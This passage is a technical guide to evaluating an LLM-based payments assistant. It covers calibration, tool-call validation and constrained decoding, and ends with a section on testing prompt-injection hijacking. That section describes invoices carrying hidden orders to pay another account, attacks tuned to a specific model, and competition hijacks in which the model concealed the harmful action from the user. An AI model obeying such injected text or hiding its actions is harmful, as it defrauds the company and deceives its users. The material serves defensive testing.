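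Isotonic regression can correct some calibration curves that temperature scaling can't. It fits a series of steps that can rise or stay level but never fall as confidence increases. For example, if answers marked 90–95% are right 80% of the time and an equal number marked 95–99% are right 78% of the time, it assigns both groups a confidence of 79%. It easily fits chance patterns in a small sample, so a common rule of thumb is to have at least 1,000 labelled answers.

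Neither method guarantees an error rate, so the company needs to check the corrected scores and the threshold on new labelled answers. In the land-records study, the lowest threshold that reached 99% accuracy on one set of pages reached 98.7% on another. That difference is within the margin of error, but a threshold chosen because it only just passed will often do slightly worse on new data.

The labelled sample should also include invoices from many suppliers. Lonkar points out that invoices from the same supplier may not be independent, so 200 invoices from ten suppliers provide less evidence than 200 from a hundred. For the final check, the company should include suppliers whose invoices it didn't use for the correction.

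### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods use a labelled sample to set a threshold with a statistical guarantee. The basic version, split conformal prediction, returns a set of possible answers. For the payments assistant, these could be the purchase orders that might match an invoice:

1. Take n labelled invoices and record 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct order.
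2. Sort these values from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable share of misses. With 200 invoices and an α of 4%, this is the 193rd value.
3. For a new invoice, keep every order for which 1 minus its probability is no higher than that value.

The set will then contain the correct order at least 96% of the time on average. With fewer than 24 labelled invoices, the position in step 2 is past the end of the list, so the method has to keep every order. Several hundred invoices are better, because the result then depends less on which ones are in the sample.

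The 96% applies to all invoices together, so automating only those whose set contains just one order could produce an error rate above 4%. If half the invoices have one-order sets and all the misses fall among them, the error rate in the automated half is 8%.

Jin and colleagues used a different conformal method, Learn-Then-Test, which limits the error rate among the answers the system approves. It accepts a threshold only if the labelled data provide enough evidence that the error rate is below the chosen limit. A company that tests one threshold fixed in advance needs at least 74 approved answers with no errors to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 4%. With 200 approved answers, it can allow at most three errors.

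| Method | What it guarantees | Labelled answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | The order of the scores stays the same; no guaranteed error rate | A few hundred |
| Isotonic regression | The order never reverses, though scores may tie; no guaranteed error rate | About 1,000 or more |
| Split conformal prediction, 4% misses | The set contains the right answer at least 96% of the time on average | At least 24, preferably several hundred |
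| Learn-Then-Test, 4% errors | Errors among automated answers stay below the limit, with a chosen level of confidence | At least 74 above the threshold at 95% confidence |

The conformal guarantees assume exchangeability, which means roughly that the labelled and future cases come from the same mix, in no particular order. This assumption fails if the company labels invoices in spring and then takes on foreign suppliers in autumn. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression can fail for the same reason. No calculation on the old sample will reveal the problem, so the company has to keep labelling new invoices.

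### How training affects calibration

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that language models could partly judge their own knowledge. According to *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026), the models assigned higher confidence to correct answers, but their self-assessment was imperfect. Later work shows that training a base model to be an assistant can make its calibration much worse.

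*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open-weight models on MMLU's multiple-choice questions. It measured confidence from the token probabilities of the answer options.

| Model | Accuracy, base → tuned | ECE, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% → 69.1% | 0.066 → 0.167 |
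| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% → 79.3% | 0.057 → 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% → 73.0% | 0.043 → 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% → 83.2% | 0.040 → 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% → 58.1% | 0.062 → 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% → 74.5% | 0.103 → 0.245 |

Every model became more accurate but less well calibrated. Training caused most of the loss of calibration, but using the chat template added almost 3 percentage points to expected calibration error (ECE) on average. The models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when the same answer appeared in the user's message. A company that asks a model to state its confidence as a percentage can therefore try putting the assistant's answer in a new user message and asking how likely it is to be right. This lowered average ECE for all three ways of asking tested.

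The type of further training also affects how well a model's confidence predicts its success. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems with different methods. They measured how well each model's confidence before it started reasoning predicted which problems it would solve. The AUROC was 0.594 for the original, 0.644 for a copy trained to imitate a larger model's token choices on its own attempts, and 0.320 for a copy trained by reinforcement learning. Because its AUROC was below 0.5, the last copy tended to be more confident about problems it then failed than about those it solved.

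The results were different when confidence was measured after the reasoning. Li and colleagues had each model solve a problem many times, then compared a vote among all its solutions with a vote among the 10% it was most confident in. Using only the most confident solutions raised accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8% for the copy trained with reinforcement learning, but lowered it from 59.8% to 54.4% for a copy trained on worked solutions. A company that trains a model on its own invoices can't assume that a confidence score that worked before training will still work afterwards.

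### Does more reasoning help?

The evidence is mixed on whether longer reasoning makes a model's confidence more accurate. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that models adjusted their confidence more accurately as they explored alternatives and went back over earlier steps. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) found that longer reasoning made models more overconfident about statements on climate science. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025), moving from low to high reasoning effort raised expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, by 7 percentage points for OpenAI's o3-mini and by 2 for Claude.

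The task probably explains some of the disagreement. In the grading study by Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues, the reasoning version of an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had a lower ECE than the ordinary version on long chemistry answers (0.142 against 0.197), but a higher ECE on two sets of short answers (0.161 against 0.126, and 0.198 against 0.132). Changing the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b moved its ECE by less than 0.01. Differences in accuracy may also explain part of the apparent benefit of reasoning, since Yang and colleagues found that adjusting for accuracy often reversed the ranking of reasoning and non-reasoning modes.

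### Does calibration carry over to another task?

A good result on one kind of question is weak evidence about another. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) trained predictors on models' internal activations and found that they transferred between similar datasets but not reliably between factual recall, logic and mathematics. A predictor trained on invoice matching may therefore work for credit notes but not for questions about tax rules.

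Tools can also change calibration. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that tools that supply evidence tend to make agents overconfident because the evidence can be noisy, while tools that verify results keep confidence closer to actual accuracy. The payments assistant's email reader supplies evidence, so the company should measure confidence with real emails in the conversation instead of typed summaries.

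### Measuring again after a change

A new prompt, numerical precision or inference engine can change the model's confidence scores even if accuracy stays the same. Kim and Kang found that a correction fitted under one prompt did not carry over to another. Some settings also determine whether an engine reports token probabilities before or after applying the sampling temperature.

In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) measured how precision and temperature affect eight small open-weight models. They set conformal thresholds under one configuration and used them under another, with the same weights and questions from the same test. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the resulting sets of answers were supposed to contain the right one 90% of the time. For 4-bit models at a temperature of 0.5, they did so 90.2%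 of the time with thresholds from the same configuration, but 63.9% of the time on average with thresholds from other configurations, and 50.8% in the worst case.

The researchers' configurations included temperatures up to 2, which few companies would use for invoices, so a typical update should do less damage. The effect also depended on the task. On a set of function calls for mobile phones, the average stayed within a few points of the target. But the researchers found no rule that predicted which changes would be harmful, so a company has to measure the effect of each change.

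Rechecking calibration after a change takes little work if the company has kept its labelled invoices. It runs them through the model again, redraws the reliability diagram and counts the errors above the threshold. If the scores have moved, the company refits the correction on part of the sample and checks it on the rest. Unchanged calibration doesn't show that the model still refuses harmful requests, so the company needs to test that separately.

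Between updates, the company should also have a clerk check a random sample of the automated answers. Otherwise people see only the answers the assistant marked as doubtful, and nobody learns how often the confident ones are wrong. Checking 100 a month at $2 each costs $200, and the checks also provide new labelled invoices for the next correction.

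## Are the model's tool calls valid, and are they the right calls?

A tool call can be malformed, in which case no software can run it, or well formed but wrong, in which case the software does the wrong thing. For example, if the payments assistant writes a well-formed call to pay ten times the right amount, the software will send that amount.

### From schema to call and back

Developers usually write tool schemas in JSON, a text format for structured data. The payment tool's schema might look like this:

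```json
{
  "name": "schedule_payment",
  "description": "Schedule a bank transfer to an approved supplier.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "supplier": {"type": "string"},
      "amount": {"type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0},
      "currency": {"type": "string", "enum": ["EUR", "GBP", "USD"]},
      "date": {"type": "string", "format": "date"}
    },
    "required": ["supplier", "amount", "currency", "date"],
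    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

Most chat templates insert the tool schema into the prompt as text. For Kimi K3, a Python program builds the token sequence directly, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026). Either way, the schema is only input to the model, and nothing in the weights forces the output to follow it.

To call a tool, the model writes an opening marker, the tool's name, the arguments and a closing marker, in the format it learned in training. The parser has to recognise that format to turn the call back into data.

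### Five levels of checking

| Level | What has to be true | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Parsing | The parser can extract a tool name and arguments | Compare the parser's output with the raw text |
| 2. Tool offered | The tool was on the list sent with this request | Look it up in the list |
| 3. Schema | Required arguments are present, with allowed types and values | Run a schema validator |
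| 4. True values | The arguments agree with the request and the documents | Compare with recorded correct values |
| 5. Right decision | The assistant should have made this call at this point | Compare with a recorded correct decision |

Ordinary code can check the first three levels on every call, in testing and in daily use. The last two need test cases for which a person has recorded the right answer.

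Suppose a clerk asks the assistant to pay Harlow Steel's €1,840 invoice on December 18 if it matches the purchase order. The table shows four possible calls when the invoice matches and a fifth when it doesn't.

| Call | Parsing | Offered | Schema | Values | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount sent as the text "€1,840" | Pass | Pass | **Fail** | | |
| Call to `send_wire`, a tool the application never offered | Pass | **Fail** | | | |
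| Amount of 18400 | Pass | Pass | Pass | **Fail** | |
| Amount of 1840, with everything else correct | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The same call, but the invoice doesn't match the order | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | **Fail** |

Checking that the model calls only the tools it was offered matters when the application can run any tool installed on the server. Without this check, a clerk's assistant could call a tool that only managers may use.

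The result of the schema check depends on how the company sets up its validator. Some validators convert text to numbers before checking, so the text "1.840", which a German supplier would write for 1,840, could become 1.84. Many also ignore `"format": "date"` by default, so "next Friday" passes as a date.

Models are better at following a format than at filling it with the right values. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), all 21 models produced acceptable JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. A company can avoid some of these errors by giving the model fewer values to copy. For example, if a payment tool uses the invoice number to look up the amount, the model can't miscopy the amount.

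Testers should record the first level at which each call fails, because that failure often causes later ones. In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) traced many wrong arguments to an earlier choice of the wrong tool. When they told GPT-5.4-mini to reason about its arguments, it still completed only 21 of 30 tasks with unclear requests. On another 30 tasks, where they had given tools obscure names, adding the familiar names raised the number it completed from 21 to 30.

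### How Kimi K2 lost most of its tool calls

Parsing failures often come from the runtime stack rather than the model. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a case in which an engineer ran Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K2 on vLLM and tried to match the results of Moonshot's own service on a test of about 4,000 requests.

| Set-up | Responses with a tool call | Valid calls | Share valid |
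|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's service | 1,286 | 1,286 | 100% |
| vLLM, first attempt | 248 | 218 | 88% |
| vLLM, after repairs | 1,325 | 1,007 | 76% |

Most of the missing calls caused no error message. In 3,705 cases, the first vLLM set-up returned a normal-looking text reply. The engineer found three causes.

Kimi's chat template needs an argument that adds a marker to open the assistant's turn. For security, vLLM passes a template only the arguments that the model's code lists by name. Kimi's code accepted this one through a catch-all parameter, so vLLM dropped it without warning. The prompt ended after the user's message, and the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering. An engineer found the fault by building the prompt outside vLLM and sending it in as finished text, which fixed most of the failures. Moonshot then listed the argument by name in Kimi's code.

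When an earlier message contained a tool call and no text, its content was an empty string, which vLLM converted into a list with one empty item. The template could handle only strings, so it printed the list's code, including its brackets, into the prompt. Moonshot changed the template to handle both strings and lists.

Moonshot's Kimi K2 labels each tool call with an identifier such as `functions.search:2`. If the conversation contained identifiers from another system, such as `search:0`, the model sometimes imitated them. vLLM's parser split identifiers at the full stop, so it threw away any call whose identifier had none, even if the rest of the call was correct. Moonshot's own service avoids this by renaming old identifiers before they reach the model, and a company running the weights itself can do the same.

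The repairs more than quadrupled the number of valid calls but lowered the share of calls that were valid from 88% to 76%. A company that tracked only that share would have concluded that the repairs had made tool calling worse. The remaining failures included calls to tools that weren't available in the current request, such as an image generator mentioned earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's service prevents these calls with constrained decoding, which restricts the tokens the model can choose. vLLM had no equivalent for this model at the time.

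Two of the three faults appear only when the conversation already contains a tool call, so a test of single messages would miss them. Before a company runs a larger test, it should print the exact prompt for a conversation with several calls, including a call with no accompanying text, and compare the prompt with the format in the developer's documentation.

### What the K2 Vendor Verifier measures

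The 4,000 requests come from Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, a test for anyone who serves the model. It reports two measures. Schema accuracy is the share of responses with tool calls that pass validation, which is 1,007 / 1,325, or 76%, for the repaired vLLM. The other measure, F1, is agreement with Moonshot's service on when to call a tool:

precision = requests where both called a tool / requests where the tested deployment did

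recall = requests where both called a tool / requests where Moonshot's service did

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The repaired vLLM called a tool on 1,325 requests and Moonshot's service on 1,274 in the run used for comparison. The published percentages imply that both called a tool on 1,086 of the same requests. Precision is therefore 82%, recall is 85% and F1 is 83.6%.

An F1 of 83.6% is about as high as this test allows. When Moonshot ran its own service repeatedly, the runs agreed only 84% of the time on average, because sampling makes the decision to call a tool vary. Moonshot accepts anything above 80% for this version of the model and above 73% for the more variable K2 Thinking. By this standard, the repaired vLLM called tools about as often as it should, and its remaining problem was invalid calls.

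A deployment's tool calls can also be valid without being the right calls. In Moonshot's results from November 2025, all 1,042 of Groq's calls were valid, but its F1 was 69.5%. With K2 Thinking, the provider Chutes made 3,657 calls where Moonshot's service made 1,958. These results are too old for choosing a provider now, but they show why a company needs to measure both validity and F1.

A deployment can agree with the reference and still be wrong. If Moonshot's service searches the web for something the model already knows, a deployment has to make the same unnecessary search to agree with it. F1 also doesn't account for which tool was called, so a deployment that schedules a payment where the reference looks up an order counts as agreeing. The measure helps find faults in how a deployment runs the model, but to learn whether its assistant calls tools at the right times, a company has to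 compare the assistant's decisions with those recorded by its own staff.

A company that uses Kimi K2 Thinking can run half of the test, 2,000 requests, with EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*. Moonshot AI has since made the tool-call test one of six checks in a wider suite, which it describes in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*.

### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding makes it impossible for the model to write certain kinds of invalid call. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *XGrammar-2*, describe an engine component that does this in vLLM and SGLang. The process has five steps:

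1. The engine turns the tool schemas into a grammar, a set of rules for which text may follow which.
2. The model scores every token in its vocabulary, as usual.
3. The engine finds the tokens that would break the grammar and sets their scores to minus infinity, which makes their probability zero.
4. It samples from the tokens that remain, which keep their odds relative to each other.
5. It moves to the next position in the grammar and repeats steps 2 to 4 until the call is complete.

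The grammar can apply to only part of the reply. *XGrammar-2* lets the model write freely until it produces the marker that opens a call to a particular tool, then applies the grammar for that tool's arguments until the call ends.

Suppose the model has just written the field name for the amount. It gives a 60% probability to a quotation mark, 30% to the digit 1 and 10% to the digit 2. A quotation mark would turn the amount into text, so the grammar rules it out, and the probabilities of the digits rise to 75% and 25%. The amount will now be a number, but there is a 25% chance that it starts with 2, the wrong digit.

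Constrained decoding with a complete and correctly implemented grammar guarantees that a tool call parses, names an offered tool and fits the schema. It doesn't guarantee that the values are true or that the call is the right one. A call can still be invalid if the reply reaches its length limit partway through the call, or if the schema contains a rule that the engine doesn't support, so the application should still validate every call.

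Li, Dong and colleagues measured the effect on version 3 of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used public benchmark:

| Model | Valid arguments, without → with constraint | Correct calls, without → with constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22% → 100% | 6% → 33% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41% → 100% | 33% → 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% → 100% | 59% → 81% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52% → 100% | 46% → 86% |

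The gains are large because these older models often wrote malformed calls. Even with every argument valid, the smallest model got two thirds of its calls wrong and the largest about one in seven.

A required argument can force the model to invent a value. If a clerk gives no payment date and the model has already started the call, the model can't end the call without a date because the grammar requires one. The company can reduce this risk by letting the model leave the field empty and having the application ask the clerk for the date.

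### Does the constraint make answers worse?

Researchers disagree about whether requiring a format makes a model less accurate, partly because they compare different things. Asking a model for JSON changes the prompt, while constrained decoding limits which tokens it can choose. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the two effects separately on six open-weight models. Asking for a particular format lowered accuracy on mathematics, science and logic questions by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Most of the recent closed models lost little or no accuracy when asked for a format. Letting the open models reason freely first and format the answer afterwards recovered most of the loss.

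Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that enforcement doesn't hurt at all if the prompt, the reasoning and the expected format stay the same. Let Z be the total probability the model gives to allowed tokens at one step. Then

probability of the correct answer with the constraint = probability without it / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

Each Z along the path to the correct answer is at most 1, so dividing by Z can only raise that answer's probability or leave it unchanged. In the amount example, Z is 0.4, so the chance of the digit 1 rises from 30% to 30% / 0.4, or 75%. The team's experiments on models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters supported the argument.

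The proof has two conditions that matter in practice. First, the correct answer has to fit the grammar, which it doesn't if a supplier bills in Swiss francs and the schema allows only euros, pounds and dollars. Second, the model's reasoning has to be the same with and without the constraint, so the proof doesn't cover a grammar that leaves the model no room to reason before it answers. The proof also counts a correct answer in the wrong format as wrong, which is reasonable for a tool call but makes the constraint look better than it would if people read the answers.

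Some results are much less favourable. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) kept the task and schema fixed and found that the constraint lowered scores by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), the constraint raised one weak model's accuracy from 0% to 75% but cut the first-try accuracy of a large model, Hermes-4-405B, from 92.5% to 35.0%. A company can't predict the effect from a model's size or another model's result, so it should run its test cases with the constraint on and off.

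Tool calls carry two further risks that question-and-answer tests don't show. The first is that a model may call a tool when none fits. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) gave small Qwen3 models the same 200 requests twice, once with the right tool among ten and once with that tool removed, so that the correct answer was "None". Compared with free generation, constraining the output to a grammar that always allowed "None" made every model better at picking the right tool. But the smallest model's accuracy at declining English requests fell from 65% to 35.5%, and accuracy at declining fell clearly in four of the six combinations of model and language. The largest model tested had 4 billion parameters, so bigger ones may do better.

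A grammar for the final reply can also block tool calls completely. Many applications require the assistant to answer in a fixed JSON form so that other software can read it. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (Li, Zhang and Lv, 2026) tested six open-weight models with both this requirement and tools turned on. The share of sessions with a tool call fell from 100% to 0% for all six, even when the request made a tool call compulsory. For Qwen models, the paper traced the cause to the angle bracket that opens a tool call, which the reply grammar did not allow.

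The replies still had the correct form, but some contained invented search results. A payments assistant with this fault could report a payment as scheduled without having called any tool. Tool calls returned to 100% when the model ran in two passes, the first with tools but no reply format and the second with a reply format but no tools. The extra pass takes time, but a company can skip it if its own engine doesn't show the fault.

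### What public benchmarks cover

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that tests whether models call functions correctly in response to users' requests. In version 4, agent tasks such as web search and memory make up 40% of the total score, conversations with several turns 30%, single requests 20% and cases where no function is relevant 10%. In October 2026, LLM Reference's tracking page, *BFCL*, listed scores from 7.2 to 77.5 for 56 model variants. The page doesn't record how testers ran the leading model, so small differences between scores mean little.

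The weighting of the overall score also matters to a company with a payment tool. A model that calls a function in every case where none is relevant loses only 10 points, so a buyer should look up the score for those cases separately.

A model can look more reliable on a benchmark with clear requests and unchanging tools than it will be in use. Zheng and colleagues found that seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, completed 97.9% of ordinary single-call tasks on average. The average fell to 91.8% when the researchers changed tool names and descriptions, and to 77.3% when they made requests indirect, incomplete, distracting or contradictory.

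### What happens when a schema changes?

Tools change after deployment, often without anyone thinking of the change as a change to the assistant. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, made three kinds of change to the tools in 300 dialogues and measured the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B:

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
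| Outdated examples or marketing language in the description | 76.0% | 74.7% |
| Renamed or reordered parameters | 76.7% | 76.0% |
| One extra tool with a similar description | 75.7% | 71.0% |
| All three | 76.3% | 71.3% |

Of the changes tested, only adding a tool had much effect, so a company should rerun its tool tests when it adds one, even if the existing tools stay the same. The result may not hold for larger changes. The researchers compared their changes with 11 real ones announced by Notion and the payments company Stripe, and two of those were restructurings too large for the test to represent. An attacker who can edit a tool's description may be able to steer the model's calls.

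Sending validation errors back to the model can repair many failures. On 200 BFCL tasks with heavier changes, Qwen3.5-9B got 59.0% right. A plain retry raised this to 61.0%, and a retry with the validator's error report and a summary of the tool raised it to 79.5%. But the repair instructions tell the model to infer missing arguments from the conversation. Inferring them may be acceptable for a search, but for a payment the application should ask the clerk.

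Scoring can also count trivial differences in text as failures. Of 13 failures on other models that the repair didn't fix, 11 were differences such as that between "the office" and "Office". Testers can ignore capitalization in a supplier's name, but they should compare amounts, currencies and account numbers exactly.

Validation can't detect a changed unit. If a new version of the payment tool takes the amount in cents, a call with 1840, meant as euros, still fits the schema but pays €18.40. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested changed interfaces on 400 requests and found unit conversion the hardest of four types of change. Its method for making models follow the current schema cut wrong tool choices by 14 to 16 percentage points and schema violations by about 9, but wrong values by less than 1 point. A tool's developer can prevent this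 error by renaming the field to `amount_cents` when the unit changes, so calls in the old form fail validation.

### Cases in which the obvious call is wrong

A test suite also needs cases that tempt the assistant into a bad call:

| Case | Example | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No suitable tool | The clerk wants to cancel a payment, and the assistant can only schedule them | Explain that it can't, and make no call |
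| Missing argument | The clerk gives no payment date, and the company has no rule for choosing one | Ask for the date |
| Conflicting values | The clerk types €1,480, but the invoice shows €1,840 | Point out the difference and wait for an answer |
| Outdated schema version | Earlier calls in the conversation use a form that the tool no longer accepts | Use the current form |

For the outdated schema, testers should also send an old-style call directly to the application and check that the application refuses to run it. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) merged 13 tools into 5 and set its test environment to reject old-style calls as invalid, even though they described the same action.

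Each of the first three cases in the table needs a matching case in which a tool call is right, because an assistant that never calls a tool would pass all three. Testers can easily copy Lee's design by running the same request with and without the necessary tool. For a missing argument, they can send the same message with and without the date.

The results should report each level separately. Suppose 200 requests require a payment and 100 don't. On the first 200, the assistant makes 196 calls that parse. Of these, 190 name an offered tool and fit the schema, and 181 of those also have the right values. On the other 100, it makes 12 valid payment calls. Of its 208 calls, 202 are valid, or 97%, but 21 of the valid calls are wrong. Nine would pay the wrong amount or the wrong supplier, and 12 would make a payment when none was required.

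## What happens when a tool returns hostile or faulty data?

A valid and correct tool call can still return data that leads the assistant to make a bad call next. A supplier's email may contain text written to steer the assistant, or the purchase-order system may return yesterday's figures. To test for these problems, a company has to control what the tools return.

### How an invoice can give orders

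When the payments assistant opens a supplier's invoice, the invoice's text enters the model's input alongside the company's instructions. Markers show which part came from a tool, and developers train models to treat that part as information rather than instructions. But nothing in the software stops the model from acting on a sentence in the invoice.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers solved this by fixing the structure of the command before inserting the text, which works because database commands have a formal grammar. Ordinary language has no such grammar, so no parser can reliably separate a supplier's remark from an order to the assistant.

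Invoices are a difficult case because the assistant is supposed to act on the amount, due date and bank account they list. An attacker can add an instruction, somewhere a clerk is unlikely to look, to use another account or skip the purchase-order check. If the assistant obeys, the attacker has hijacked it. A forged invoice that only lists the fraudster's account is ordinary fraud, which could also fool a clerk, and the remedy is to check the account against the supplier's records.

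A model that refuses harmful questions may still be easy to hijack, because the attacker's request often looks like routine office work. Models also refuse less when they have tools. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) found that eight open-weight models refused harmful requests 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points less often when the requests were made as tool calls than when they were made in conversation.

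### Building a hijacking test

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a good design to copy. The benchmark simulates an office, a workplace chat, a travel agency and a bank. Each test case has the same parts, which a company can recreate with its own tools.

| Part | In AgentDojo's bank | For the payments assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Simulated accounts and files, with 11 tools | Copies of the mailbox, purchase orders and payment system |
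| User task | Pay a bill stored in a file | Pay this morning's invoice if it matches the order |
| Attacker task | Send money to the attacker's account | Pay the invoice into a different account |
| Place of insertion | A marked spot in data that an outsider could plausibly control | The body of an email, an attached invoice or a supplier's web page |
| Check on the user task | Code inspects the reply and the state of the accounts | The right supplier has received the right amount once |
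| Check on the attacker task | Code looks for the attacker's transaction | The other account has received money |

Debenedetti and colleagues paired every user task with every attacker task in the same setting. The bank setting has 16 user tasks and 9 attacker tasks, which makes 144 cases. The four settings together have 629. A company could start with 20 user tasks and 5 attacker tasks, which would make 100 cases.

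The attack has to be in data that the assistant will read. AgentDojo stores the sequence of tool calls that solves each user task, so testers can put the attack in the result of one of those calls. Ordinary code then compares the environment before and after the run. An LLM judge would be a poor substitute because an attack that hijacks the assistant might hijack the judge too.

Testers should also give the assistant each attacker task directly, as if a clerk had asked for it. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes this as a baseline for what an attack could achieve under the best conditions. When Narisetty and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, it could complete only three of six attacker tasks in the office setting even when asked directly. Its hijacking rate there was 0%, but that is not evidence of resistance for the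 three tasks it could not complete.

### Measuring usefulness along with attacks

AgentDojo reports three measures:

- Usefulness without attack is the share of user tasks that the assistant completes when all the data is harmless.
- Usefulness under attack is the share of attacked cases in which it completes the user's task with no harmful side effects.
- Attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which it completes the attacker's task.

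The last measure is misleading on its own, as these invented results show:

| Assistant | Usefulness without attack | Usefulness under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never calls a tool | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Stops work whenever it detects an attack | 90% | 3% | 1% |
| Ignores most attacks and finishes the task | 90% | 86% | 2% |

An assistant that does nothing has the lowest attack success rate, so this rate alone doesn't show whether an assistant can do its job. An assistant that stops work when it detects an attack is safe from most theft, but anyone who can email the company can block its payments. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) counts a case as a failure if the assistant detects the attack but doesn't complete the user's task.

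Defences that stop attacks equally well can differ widely in how useful they leave the assistant. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) measured an attack success rate of 7.5% for both DeBERTa and PromptArmor, but the assistant's usefulness was 40% with DeBERTa and 90% with PromptArmor. CaMeL, a stricter design that tracks where each piece of data came from, had the lowest attack success rate, 2.5%, and a usefulness of 27.5%. All these percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 test cases, so the difference between 2.5% and 7.5% may be only two cases. The differences in usefulness are much too large to come from so few cases.

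### Attacks written for the model under test

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, shows how much more often attacks can succeed when testers write them for a particular model. CAISI ran AgentDojo on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was one of the most resistant models of the time and is now several generations old. The benchmark's strongest included attack succeeded 11% of the time.

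CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then used some of the office tasks to write new attacks against that model, and tested them on others they had set aside. The strongest attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the system.

In a separate experiment, CAISI tried five attacker tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have risen close to 100%, so the attacks must have kept failing in some cases.

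CAISI also recommends reporting each attacker task separately. Its five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files, and averaging their success rates gives them all equal weight. For the payments assistant, the report should show separately how often attacks cause a payment to the wrong account, even if most other attacks fail.

### What does a success rate of 0.5% mean?

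*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) describes a large public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the model carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and participants hijacked every model at least once.

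The 0.5% figure is the share of all attempts that succeeded, including those by people who were still experimenting. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, of which roughly 60 succeeded, across 13 of 37 scenarios. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same models, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. The 0.5% figure therefore understates the chance that a hostile email succeeds once an attacker has found a text that works.

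Open weights make that search easier because an attacker who knows which model a company uses can download it, try thousands of texts in private and send only the best one. Limits on how many emails a sender can get through won't slow this down. But the attacker still has to guess the company's system prompt and tools. The competition's participants saw the whole conversation and knew which tool call they needed, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are in a single turn.

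At 0.5%, the model is not immune, but it was much harder to hijack than a model at 8.5% under the same rules. However, a company can't multiply this rate by the number of incoming emails to predict losses, because real attackers differ from the participants in skill, knowledge and persistence.

In the competition, attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, but none of the attacks that had broken the open-weight Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes the same pattern. A company should therefore prefer attacks that have succeeded against robust models, since passing a test built from attacks on weak models is much less informative.

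### Do defences hold when attackers adapt?

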